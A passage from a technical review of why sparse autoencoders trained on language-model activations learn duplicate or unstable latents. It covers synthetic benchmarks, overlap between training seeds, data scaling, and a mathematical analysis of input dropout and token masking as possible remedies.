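| Uniqueness | Find each latent's most similar planted feature, then divide the number of different features found by the number of latents | About 88% |
| Mean correlation coefficient (MCC) | Match latents to features one to one, then average the cosine similarities, ignoring signs | About 0.15 |
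| F1 | Treat each latent as a detector for its most similar feature, and combine the share of its firings that are correct (precision) with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches (recall) | Low |

Random latents have high uniqueness even though none of their matches is good, because the benchmark has four times as many features as the SAE has latents, and two random latents rarely match the same feature. Uniqueness can therefore reveal copies only when a high MCC shows that the matches are meaningful.

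MCC is an average, so it doesn't show how the similarity is distributed. A score of 0.71 could mean that every latent lies halfway between two features, or that two-thirds of the latents match a feature perfectly and the rest are random. Even with a perfect MCC, most features would remain undiscovered, because 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the 16,384 features one to one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed poorly. Reconstruction was best with Matching Pursuit SAEs, but their MCC and F1 were poor. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder until it has chosen k latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly to each other, falling between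 Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on both reconstruction and MCC and F1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same, which changes how much the features' directions overlap. More overlap worsened reconstruction for the other designs but improved it for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even as their MCC and F1 fell. This is probably because overlapping directions give the step-by-step search more ways to fit an input with the wrong latents. The Matching Pursuit SAEs also had no dead latents in any setting, so they used all their latents and reconstructed inputs very well while recovering the features poorly.

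The best F1 of any SAE was about 0.88, even though the data fits the assumptions behind SAEs exactly. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. This comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because each had its own tuned threshold, while an SAE latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The classifiers also covered only the 4,096 most common features. A higher L0 improved the latents' recall but reduced their precision, so changing L0 doesn't close the gap.

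SAEs can also learn features' directions more accurately while detecting less accurately when those features fire. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more between inputs, MCC rose for every SAE design while F1 fell. Stronger variation makes a feature's direction easier to learn, but it also makes the feature's weak occurrences harder to tell from interference. Plain L1 SAEs had the best MCC under these conditions, and the two researchers couldn't explain why.

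The benchmark probably understates the problem of near-copies, because all its features have fixed directions, while the near-copies that lower the reconstruction loss mostly come from features whose direction varies. It also can't match the number of features in a language model or the strength of their correlations, because nobody knows these values. A method that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on real activations, but one that succeeds still needs to be tested on them.

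A smaller experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data well even when its latents match the underlying concepts poorly. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) made artificial versions of the vectors that models such as CLIP produce for images and captions. They trained Matching Pursuit SAEs on data in which images and text used the same direction for each shared concept. The SAEs explained at least 99% of the variance, but their latents' firing matched the planted concepts with an accuracy of only 0.29. Adding a loss term that rewards an image and its caption for activating the same latents raised this to 0.52 without hurting reconstruction. On data where the image and text directions differed, SAEs with and without the extra term both scored about 0.82, so the term helped only when images and text shared directions,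 as it assumes.

### Training again with another seed

We don't know the true features of a real model, so the closest substitute for a list of them is another SAE trained on the same activations. If one SAE learns a feature and the other doesn't, at least one of their dictionaries is incomplete.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160m. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one between runs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

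Two runs shared only 42% of their latents. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. At 42% overlap, two dictionaries of equal size together hold 1.58 times as many distinct latents as one, so each contains about 63% of the combined set.

The total number of latents available to find could be larger still. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking one catch and checking what fraction of a second catch is marked. Treating the two runs as two catches with an overlap of 0.42 gives an estimate of 1/0.42, or about 2.4 times the size of one dictionary. This estimate would be too low if some features are easier to learn than others, and too high if the two runs describe the same features in different ways.

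The share of a run's latents that appear in no other run falls slowly as the number of runs grows. With nine seeds, it was still about 35%. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to this decline and found that the fit was much better when the curve allowed for some latents that would never be matched, however many runs there were.

Duplicates within a run explain little of the mismatch. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share when they let several latents match the same neighbour. The strictness of the rule explains more. In an earlier post, EleutherAI also reported a looser count that ignores the 0.7 threshold and only requires the two matchings to agree. By that count, more than 30% of latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents still had no counterpart.

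Rare latents were the least likely to recur, and latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average. But some unshared latents had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted when it fired with 86.5% accuracy. It was matched, with a similarity of 0.10, to a latent in the other run that fired on fragments of words.

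Overlap fell as width or k increased and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This fits the 94% match rate that Leask and colleagues found for L1 SAEs of equal size, although their dictionaries also split features into finer ones. Using overlap to compare a new training method with an old one is therefore fair only if width, k and training length are the same.

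A low match rate can exaggerate the difference between two runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents that don't recur from run to run still tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces. For example, one run might represent a four-dimensional feature with four perpendicular latents, while another uses four perpendicular latents that each mix the first four equally, with some signs reversed. No latent in one run would have a similarity above 0.5 to any latent in the other, so coverage at a threshold of 0.7 would be zero, even though both sets span the same space.

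According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others mostly respond to rare surface forms of text. Pooling the distinct latents from several runs produced more stable SAEs that explained as much variance. The share of unmatched latents therefore overstates how much of the model's behaviour a single dictionary misses, though it may indicate fairly well how many rare features the dictionary misses.

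Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) applied MCC to pairs of SAEs and found that, on synthetic data, a high score between runs reliably indicated that the SAEs had recovered the planted features. But two runs can make the same mistake. Absorption, for example, lowers the training loss, so it can appear in every run, and matching the runs to each other wouldn't reveal it.

### Does more data help?

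If longer training makes dictionaries agree more, limited data might be part of the problem. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose:

| Model | SAE | Shared at 5M tokens | Shared at 25M | Shared at 50M | Both matchings agree at 50M, any similarity |
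|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% | 85% |
| Pythia-160m | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% | 80% |
| Pythia-160m | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% | 69% |

Reconstruction levelled off with far less data than the latents needed to stabilise. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the language model's predictive ability survives when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. For a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B with k = 80, 98.4% survived after 5 million training tokens and 98.9% after 500 million. Yet after 5 million tokens, only about 1% of the BatchTopK latents on that model strictly matched the reference. Stopping training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore leave a dictionary that was still changing.

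The last column of the table uses a much weaker test. It requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings assign a latent the same partner, even if the two latents are not similar. In one such pair on Gemma, the latent from the small run fired on medical topics and its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code.

The cause is less certain because the small runs may have lacked training time as well as data. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed, but also say that training used each selected activation once. With their batch size of 2,048, a single pass over 5 million tokens takes about 2,400 steps, compared with about 244,000 for 500 million.

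The runs also seem to have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would almost never happen with independent starts. A shared start can make dictionaries look more alike than the data alone would. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about earlier work that found good matches between Google DeepMind's SAEs for different layers of Gemma 2, which all started from one seed. Comparing two full 500-million-token runs with different seeds would show how much agreement to expect at best, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

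More data didn't improve every measure. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, absorption was about 10 percentage points higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million. Choosing more varied data also had mixed effects. Ghosh and colleagues picked activations far from those already chosen, which gave better autointerpretability scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons. But this method also favoured unusually long activation vectors and made reconstruction worse.

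Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the activations converges to the same directions as one trained on all of them. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions have the same directions. Duplicates can violate the second assumption. If an L1 SAE has more latents than it needs, an extra latent can have the same direction as any other latent and split its activation, or never activate, at exactly the same loss, so more data doesn't determine which of these dictionaries training will produce.

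## How dropout on the inputs works

A different training task might discourage duplicates even if more data doesn't. Input dropout hides part of each activation and trains the SAE to reconstruct the whole. It is easy to implement, but it doesn't act on duplicates directly. It can't penalize exact copies, and it makes near-copies less useful only when hiding part of the activation makes them hard to tell apart.

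### The training step

For each activation x in a batch:

1. Run the SAE on x as usual, and compute the reconstruction error and the auxiliary loss.
2. Draw a random mask m with one entry for each coordinate of x. Each entry is 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise.
3. Multiply x by the mask and divide by 1 − p. This gives the corrupted activation x̃.
4. Encode x̃ with the same weights. A TopK SAE picks the k highest scores on x̃, which may belong to different latents from those it picked on x.
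5. Decode the result, and measure its squared distance from the clean x.
6. Add that distance to the ordinary loss with weight β, and update the weights.

The full loss is

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}(x)\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \text{auxiliary} + \beta\,\|x - \hat{x}(\tilde{x})\|_2^2$$

where x̂(x̃) is the reconstruction from the corrupted activation. The extra pass roughly doubles the cost of training the SAE, but the language model still runs only once on each text. (Token masking corrupts the text instead, before the language model runs.) After training, the SAE receives clean activations only.

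Pan and colleagues write the last term as β‖x − ẑ‖² and don't define ẑ. It must be the reconstruction that the formula above calls x̂(x̃), because it needs as many coordinates as x to be subtracted from it, and they describe the method as reconstructing the original input from the perturbed one. A reader could mistake ẑ for corrupted or estimated latent activations, since they use z for the latent activations. Their poster gives no values for p or β and doesn't mention rescaling.

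Rescaling matters because the same weights have to handle clean and corrupted activations. Without the division by 1 − p, a dropout rate of 0.2 would shrink each latent's input from x by 20% on average. An SAE that reconstructed clean activations perfectly would then return about 0.8x for corrupted ones, and this shrinkage alone would produce an error equal to 4% of the activation's energy. *Dropout as Data Augmentation* (Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues, 2015) describes compensating by scaling activations either down after training or up during training. Only scaling up during training suits a loss that includes both clean and corrupted activations.

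### Denoising autoencoders

The idea is much older than SAEs. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) set a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs to zero and trained an autoencoder to restore the missing values. They trace denoising with autoencoders to 1987 work by LeCun and by Gallinari and co-workers, but they used it for a new purpose, to learn good features. They reasoned that real structure in data, such as a shape in an image, shows up in many input dimensions at once, so a network that has learned the structure can recover it from some of them. *Representation Learning* (2012) similarly argues that to undo the corruption, the network has to learn which inputs are likely, and that its reconstruction is a more probable point near the corrupted one.

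Later researchers more often masked each coordinate independently, as in the steps above. According to *Scheduled denoising autoencoders* (2014), the best results often came from networks with more hidden units than inputs, as SAEs have. But these networks trained only on corrupted inputs. Pan and colleagues keep the ordinary loss and add the denoising term, so β sets how far training moves from an ordinary SAE toward a denoising autoencoder.

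The original reason for denoising doesn't apply to SAEs. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) explain in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* that an autoencoder with at least as many hidden units as inputs can reconstruct perfectly by copying its input, without learning anything useful. Denoising prevents this, but so does sparsity, which SAEs already have. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the k largest hidden activations, as TopK SAEs do now, and reported better image classification than with denoising autoencoders or networks trained with dropout. Adding dropout to a TopK SAE therefore needs a different justification, based on what the noise does to a dictionary that is already sparse.

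### What the noise adds to the loss

The effect is easiest to calculate if the corrupted activation switches on the same latents as the clean one. With that set fixed, the SAE is just a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Let E contain the encoder rows of the active latents and D their decoder directions. A corrupted coordinate is 0 with probability p and xᵢ/(1 − p) otherwise, so its mean is xᵢ and its variance is

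$$\frac{x_i^2}{1-p} - x_i^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,x_i^2$$

If u is the noise x̃ − x, then the error on the corrupted activation is the clean error x − x̂(x) minus DEu. When we square this and average over masks, the cross term disappears because u averages zero. The noise in different coordinates is independent, so the contributions simply add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}(\tilde{x})\|_2^2 = \|x - \hat{x}(x)\|_2^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i x_i^2\,\|D e_i\|_2^2$$

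Here eᵢ is column i of E, which contains each active latent's weight on coordinate i. The last term is the penalty that dropout adds, before it is multiplied by β. It is large when the SAE relies heavily on a few large coordinates.

For example, take x = (1, 1, 1, 1), p = 0.2 and a latent that should have activation 2. The encoder row (2, 0, 0, 0) reads only the first coordinate, so on corrupted inputs it gives 0 a fifth of the time and 2.5 otherwise, with a variance of 1. The row (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also gives 2 on the clean input, but its variance is only 0.25. If the decoder direction has length 1, these variances are the penalties. Dropout therefore favours latents that spread their encoder weights over many coordinates.

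The penalty is usually small if the activation is spread over many coordinates. Suppose all n coordinates have the same size and the k active latents reconstruct x by projecting it onto the k-dimensional space they span. The penalty is then p/(1 − p) · k/n of the activation's energy. With n = 512 and p = 0.2, that is 1.6% for k = 32 and 6.3% for k = 128. The noise has 25% as much energy as the activation, but most of it falls outside that k-dimensional space, so the SAE filters it out.

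Real activations can be much less even. The noise in a coordinate is proportional to that coordinate's size, so dropout adds the most noise to outliers, including constant offsets that carry no information. If γ is the size of the mean relative to the variation around it, as in Simon and colleagues' notation, dropout on uncentred activations produces noise with p/(1 − p) · (γ² + 1) times the energy of the variation. At γ = 8 and p = 0.2, the noise has about 16 times the energy of the variation that the SAE is supposed to learn. Subtracting the mean before applying the mask reduces this to 0.25 times. Centring doesn't remove the massive activations that occur on only some tokens, so it is probably worth subtracting the first principal component as well.

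The effect of dropout also depends on the activations' coordinate axes. If a feature lies along a single coordinate, as it can when it matches one neuron, dropout removes it completely in a fraction p of cases. The effect of Gaussian noise with equal strength in every direction doesn't depend on the axes. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) derives the penalty for this noise, which is σ² Σᵢ ‖Deᵢ‖² for a fixed set of active latents. The dropout penalty differs only in that it weights each term by p/(1 − p) · xᵢ² instead of the noise variance σ². In general, the Gaussian formula is an approximation for small noise, but both formulas are exact as long as the set of active latents doesn't change.

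### Exact copies

The penalty depends on the encoder and decoder only through their product DE. Suppose a latent has encoder row w and decoder direction d, so it contributes dwᵀ to DE. If it is replaced with two copies that keep decoder direction d but have encoder rows 0.7w and 0.3w, they contribute 0.7dwᵀ + 0.3dwᵀ = dwᵀ, so the penalty doesn't change. This result about duplicates is an inference from these formulas, and Pan and colleagues didn't prove or measure it.

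In a ReLU SAE, if the offsets are split in the same way, the copies' activations add up to the original latent's on every input, clean or corrupted, even if the noise changes which latents fire. So no corruption of the input can make the loss differ between the two dictionaries. TopK does discourage copies that fire together, with or without dropout.

When the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, input noise penalizes a single latent and two copies that share its work equally. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) concluded that input noise encourages hidden units to learn orthogonal directions, but Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the equation behind this conclusion multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes and mistakenly squares the noise variance. In the corrected version, the penalty for this encoder is σ² times the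 sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all ordered pairs of active latents, including each latent with itself. For a single latent of length 1, the sum is 1. Two copies that share its work each have length 1/√2, so there are four terms of 0.25, and the sum is again 1. Similarity increases the penalty only if the latents' lengths stay the same, and then two copies that fire together overshoot the target even without noise.

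Dropout also fails to remove copies that fire on different inputs. If one copy fires in program code and the other in prose, dropout may obscure enough of the context that the wrong one fires. But both copies have the same decoder direction, so the reconstruction is just as good.

### Near-copies

This leaves near-copies, whose directions differ slightly because each covers a different part of a feature's range. They are useful only if the encoder can select the one that best fits the input, which dropout can make harder.

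Consider two latents with decoder directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1 and cosine similarity c, with encoder rows equal to the decoder directions. An activation contains d₁ at strength z, and the rest of it is perpendicular to both. Latent 1 scores z and latent 2 scores cz, so latent 1 leads by (1 − c)z. Dropout adds noise to this lead, with a standard deviation of

$$\|x\|\sqrt{\frac{2(1-c)}{n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

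if the activation's energy is spread evenly over n coordinates. If the feature holds a share f of that energy, the probability that latent 2 wins is approximately

$$q = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{f\,n\,(1-c)}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, this gives:

| Similarity of the two latents | Feature has 10% of the energy, p = 0.2 | 10%, p = 0.5 | Feature has 1% of the energy, p = 0.2 | 1%, p = 0.5 |
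|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 5% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.97 | 4% | 19% | 29% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 16% | 31% | 37% | 44% |

At a dropout rate of 0.2, all but the closest pairs of strong features remain easy to tell apart. Weak features are harder to distinguish. Uneven activations would raise the error rates because they reduce the effective number of coordinates below 512.

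Choosing the wrong latent misses 1 − c² of the feature's energy, while a single latent midway between the two would always miss (1 − c)/2. In the earlier example of a feature that points 15 degrees to either side of its mean, c is 0.87, so a midway latent misses 6.7% of the energy. Without dropout, a near-copy reduces the loss more than a latent for any new feature that occurs in less than 0.67% of inputs. With dropout at p = 0.5, β = 1 and a feature that holds 1% of the energy, the wrong latent fires on 28% of corrupted inputs and misses 25% of the feature's energy each time, or 7.0% on average. The pair is therefore slightly worse than a single latent on corrupted inputs. It is still 6.7 percentage points better on clean inputs, so its advantage across both terms is roughly halved. The threshold for new features falls to a little under 0.4%, compared with about 0.53% at p = 0.2.

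Dropout makes near-copies less useful relative to new features, but with β = 1 a near-copy is never worse than having no second latent, because that would require the wrong latent to win more than half the time. Training could therefore keep a near-copy it has already learned, and nothing in the loss moves the spare latent toward an unlearned feature. If dropout helps with duplicates, it probably does so early in training, while what each latent represents is still changing.

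Dropout could increase the number of duplicates that a similarity search finds. A latent that often fires on its neighbour's inputs learns to reconstruct those too, so its decoder direction moves toward its neighbour's. In the example with p = 0.5, if the encoder stays the same, the pair's similarity rises from 0.87 to about 0.92, above the common threshold of 0.9.

Noise also doesn't separate wasteful near-copies from useful fine distinctions. For example, if the features of Zhang and Wang's two pronoun latents (similarity 0.76) are weak, heavy dropout makes the latents hard to distinguish, just as it does with two latents that tile one feature. A higher dropout rate could therefore reduce duplication but also lose real features.

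Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed noise strong enough to change which units fire. Their loss includes a term for each pair of units that the same noise disturbs together, and they argue that this encourages units to specialize. Their evidence for specialization is mixed. In networks trained on noisy images, the noise disturbed different units more independently. But pairwise cosine similarity didn't show this specialization, because the random-looking weights of networks trained without noise were closer to orthogonal. They call for a better measure.

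These experiments used ReLU networks with no L1 penalty or TopK, and noise alone made their activations sparse. A TopK SAE is already sparse, so it would gain less from this effect. Dead latents are also worth watching for, because about 92% of units eventually died in networks trained on image embeddings with the Adam optimizer, long after the loss had levelled off. In some networks, units also died when the researchers gradually removed strong noise.

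### Doesn't dropout encourage redundancy?

A common intuition is that dropout should create duplicates, since a network that loses parts at random needs backups. For dropout on the latents, the intuition is right. Poole and colleagues show that dropping hidden units adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i \left(h_i\,\|d_i\|\right)^2$$

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. A latent that fires at 3 with a direction of length 1 contributes 9. Two copies that fire at 1.5 contribute 2.25 each, so the total halves to 4.5, and ten equal copies would cut it to 0.9. If one copy drops out, the others still supply most of the feature. Someone who puts the dropout layer after the encoder instead of before it would therefore be paying the SAE to make duplicates, at least if nothing else limits the number of active latents.

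With dropout on the inputs, a latent can tolerate a missing coordinate if it reads from several. The encoder row (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the earlier example still gives a reasonable reading when one coordinate is dropped. A second latent with the same row would not help, because it would lose the same coordinate.

The distinction between input and hidden dropout is less sharp in some other networks. Bouthillier and colleagues dropped hidden units, then searched for altered inputs that would produce nearly the same hidden activations. Classifiers trained on these inputs did about as well as classifiers trained with dropout. This can't work for exact copies in an SAE because they have the same encoder row, so no change to the input can turn one off and leave the other active.

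Dropout can also act inside the model that the SAE is meant to explain. The blog post *Superposition and Dropout* reports experiments on the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, in which dropout generally reduced superposition, although the author had expected it to encourage some redundancy. With two hidden dimensions, the network with dropout never represented all five features, however sparse the data. At most, it arranged features in opposite pairs along the axes. It also performed worse than the network without dropout. The suggested explanation is that a feature spread over several neurons is more likely to lose at least one of them. However, when features were common and differed in importance, dropout led the network to represent less important features weakly and slightly increased superposition.

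| Where dropout acts | What it sets to zero | Effect on duplicate latents |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's input | Coordinates of the activation | No penalty for exact copies; near-copies become less useful |
| The SAE's latents | Latent activations | Rewards copies that fire together |
| The studied model | The model's own neurons | Changes the features that the SAE has to find |

### When hiding data provably helps

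The best theoretical support for masking comes from sparse coding, which also represents data as sparse sums of learned directions but usually finds the weights with a search algorithm instead of an encoder. Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Data Helps*, studied what happens when the learned dictionary is larger than the true one. They assume that each data point is

$$y = Az + \varepsilon$$

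where the columns of A are the true directions, z has at most k nonzero entries, and ε is Gaussian noise that is independent in each coordinate.

Their Theorem 3.2 shows that an oversized dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the true one by fitting the noise. If the true dictionary could use 2k directions on each data point instead of k, the extra directions would fit some of the noise and lower the error by at least an amount proportional to kσ², where σ² is the noise variance. Only k directions are allowed, but a large dictionary can get around this limit by storing mixtures. If each learned direction combines two true ones, k learned directions can replace 2k true ones. The "blue square" latent also uses one direction in place of two, but here the saved direction is used to fit noise.

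The theorem holds at any signal strength, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, but it requires a very large dictionary. If the signal is bounded, the proof uses on the order of p²d learned directions, where p is the number of true directions and d is the number of dimensions. For 200 true directions in 100 dimensions, that is about 4 million, up to a constant. The theorem therefore shows that the ordinary loss can favour the wrong dictionary, but it doesn't show that this happens at the widths people use.

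Chidambaram and colleagues fix this by hiding some coordinates. The algorithm chooses the active directions and their weights from the visible coordinates only, and the loss measures error only on the hidden ones. Noise in the visible coordinates doesn't help predict noise in the hidden ones, so fitting it doesn't lower the loss. By their Theorem 3.6, the true dictionary's value of this masked loss approaches the lowest possible value as the signal grows.

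Besides independent noise, the proof assumes that the nonzero weights follow a Gaussian distribution and are found by orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that refits all the weights at each step. It also requires the true directions, restricted to the visible coordinates, to have pairwise similarities below 1/(2k − 1). Most SAE settings don't meet this condition. For example, no set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can keep every pairwise similarity below about 0.035, so the condition can't hold for that many features if k is above 14.

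The theorem also concerns whether a dictionary covers the true directions, not whether it contains duplicates. Chidambaram and colleagues measure recovery as the average distance from each true direction to the closest learned one. Extra learned directions don't increase this average, whether they are copies, mixtures or random.

Their experiments used smaller dictionaries, with between 200 and 1,000 learned directions. The data were 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, generated from 200 random true directions with five active at a time. The noise was about as strong as the signal. At each step, the masked version took 90 random coordinates as input and measured its error on the other 10.

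Whenever the dictionary was larger than the true one, training with the ordinary loss left recovery worse than at the start. The learned directions started out as sample data points, so they were somewhat informative before training. With masking, training improved recovery at every size except 1,000, where the dictionary has room to memorize every data point. Even at that size, masking did better than the ordinary loss. In another test, the dictionary started with the true directions in it. Training with the ordinary loss moved the dictionary away from them, and further in larger dictionaries, while the error with masking stayed small and nearly constant.

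The gap mostly widened as all the sizes increased together, up to 250 dimensions and 500 true directions. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because random directions don't meet its similarity condition. With five active directions, the condition limits similarity to 1/9, and about 29% of random pairs in 90 dimensions exceed that limit.

The benefit disappeared when there was little noise to fit. The researchers kept the dictionary at 1,000 directions and lowered the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate from 0.1 to 0.01. At 0.01, both methods recovered the true directions almost perfectly.

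### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to SAEs

Pan and colleagues' loss covers every coordinate, including those left in the SAE's input. With p = 0.2 and β = 1, only a tenth of the coordinates it covers are dropped from the input, because the clean term drops none and the corrupted term drops a fifth. On the other nine-tenths, an SAE can still lower its loss by fitting noise in its input.

The encoder in *Hiding Data Helps* also differs from an SAE's. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which is given the mask and fits only the visible coordinates, so with noiseless data it can often find the exact weights. An SAE's encoder can't distinguish a hidden coordinate from one whose value is zero. Rescaling corrects its readings on average, but dropout still adds the noise calculated above to each reading, even if the data has none.

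A closer equivalent would be to drop the clean term and compute the error only on the coordinates that the mask set to zero:

$$L_{hidden} = \sum_{i:\,m_i = 0} \left(x_i - \hat{x}_i(\tilde{x})\right)^2$$

This is a small change to the code and would be worth comparing with the version that scores every coordinate. It would still assume that noise in different coordinates is independent, which is doubtful for a language model. A model's activations are normally a fixed function of the text, so the apparent noise is mostly structure that the SAE hasn't learned, such as rare features. A rare feature affects many coordinates at once, so the visible coordinates help predict the hidden ones, and mixing that feature into another latent's direction can lower even the masked loss.

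## What the experiments with corrupted inputs found

Two studies have trained SAEs on corrupted inputs from language models. Pan and colleagues dropped coordinates of the activations and report fewer duplicates and a more varied dictionary, but they give almost no numbers, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced words in the text and give full tables of results. This masking reduced absorption in six of their eight comparisons, but they didn't look for duplicates.

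### Dropout on the activations

Pan and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 8 of Pythia-160m, with and without dropout, and compared them over a range of k. They presented the results in an abstract and a poster at a 2025 workshop.

| Measure | Reported effect of dropout | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of latents left after deduplication | Higher | Duplicates dying, if the count leaves out dead latents |
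| Coverage of a reference bank | Higher | Existing latents shifting slightly and crossing the threshold |
| Semantic volume | Higher | More erratic explanations of similar latents |
| Effective rank | Higher | The same, if it uses the same explanations |
| Autointerpretability score | Not lower | A different mix of latents in the scored sample |
| Reconstruction | Better | Fewer dead latents |

The poster plots every measure except reconstruction against k, but it doesn't print the values or give the dictionary width or the number of random seeds. The curves show the direction of each effect, but a reader can't tell whether the gaps are larger than the difference between two ordinary runs. The agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because semantic volume and effective rank probably both describe the same set of written explanations.

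The main published figure is that only 85% of latents in standard TopK SAEs are unique. If so, replacing every duplicate with a new feature would increase the number of distinct latents by at most 18% (15/85). The unique share probably varies a lot with k, since the axis of the deduplication plot is labeled from 60% to 85%. If only 60% of latents were unique, any remedy could increase the number of distinct latents by at most 67%.

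The axis of the coverage plot ends at 0.25, so even with dropout the SAEs seem to match at most about a quarter of the features in the bank. Duplicates probably explain little of this gap. In a hypothetical dictionary with coverage of 0.20 and 85% distinct latents, replacing every duplicate would raise coverage to only about 0.235, assuming the new latents matched the bank at the same rate as the existing distinct ones. A strict threshold or a bank much larger than the dictionary could explain much more of the gap. So could ordinary variation between runs, since two SAEs on Pythia-160m can share as few as 42% of their latents.

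The poster also doesn't define a duplicate, so it is unclear what the 85% figure counts. Its illustration shows two latents with the same written explanation. Its example of a redundant feature is a latent for the beginning of a sentence, which Pan and colleagues consider an artefact of preprocessing. If they identified duplicates by comparing explanations, their result is compatible with Lim and colleagues' finding that near-identical directions are rare. Many latents can share the explanation "start of the text" but point in quite different directions, as the latents that reconstruct massive activations do.

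The same example suggests that the training data included the first tokens of texts. Massive activations are common in first tokens, and dropout adds the most noise to large coordinates, so these tokens could account for much of the denoising loss. Some of the reported gain might come from how the SAE handles first tokens rather than from ordinary features. Repeating the comparison without first tokens would test this.

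In the abstract, Pan and colleagues describe the features as "not only more diverse but also more interpretable", but the poster reports only that interpretation scores didn't degrade. The poster's weaker claim is safer to rely on because autointerpretability scores are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored the same SAE five times and estimated that two single scores have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. An unchanged average would still be mildly encouraging, since high-scoring duplicates can raise the average of an ordinary dictionary.

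The improvement in reconstruction is more surprising. An ordinary SAE is trained directly to minimize reconstruction error on clean inputs, and adding a second reconstruction term can't lower that minimum. Dropout could still reduce the error in practice if ordinary training stops well short of the minimum, for example because many latents die early. Or the comparison may have used corrupted activations, which would favor an SAE trained with dropout. The poster gives no number for reconstruction and doesn't specify the inputs used to measure it.

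Besides the noise, the two kinds of SAE differ in how heavily the auxiliary loss is weighted relative to reconstruction. With β = 1, the loss has two reconstruction terms instead of one, so the auxiliary loss has about half the relative weight it has in the baseline. That alone could change which latents die.

### Replacing words in the text

Narayanaswamy and colleagues replace each token of the text by "..." with probability 0.3 and train the SAE to reconstruct the activations of the altered text. The method is therefore data augmentation rather than denoising, which would require the SAE to recover the activations of the original text.

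Token masking adds no noise between the SAE's input and its target, so it can't make near-copies hard to tell apart the way dropout can.

The experiments used Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK and 4,096 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The activations came from layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score without masking, then with masking, and higher is better for all scores.

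| Model | L0 | Absorption score | Explained variance (%) | Sparse probing accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 20 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 72.2 → 71.3 | 73.5 → 75.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 40 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 77.4 → 76.9 | 75.1 → 77.1 |
| Pythia-160m | 80 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 82.3 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 77.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 160 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 87.8 → 88.8 | 79.6 → 79.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 90.8 → 94.6 | 53.5 → 53.1 | 74.5 → 74.2 |
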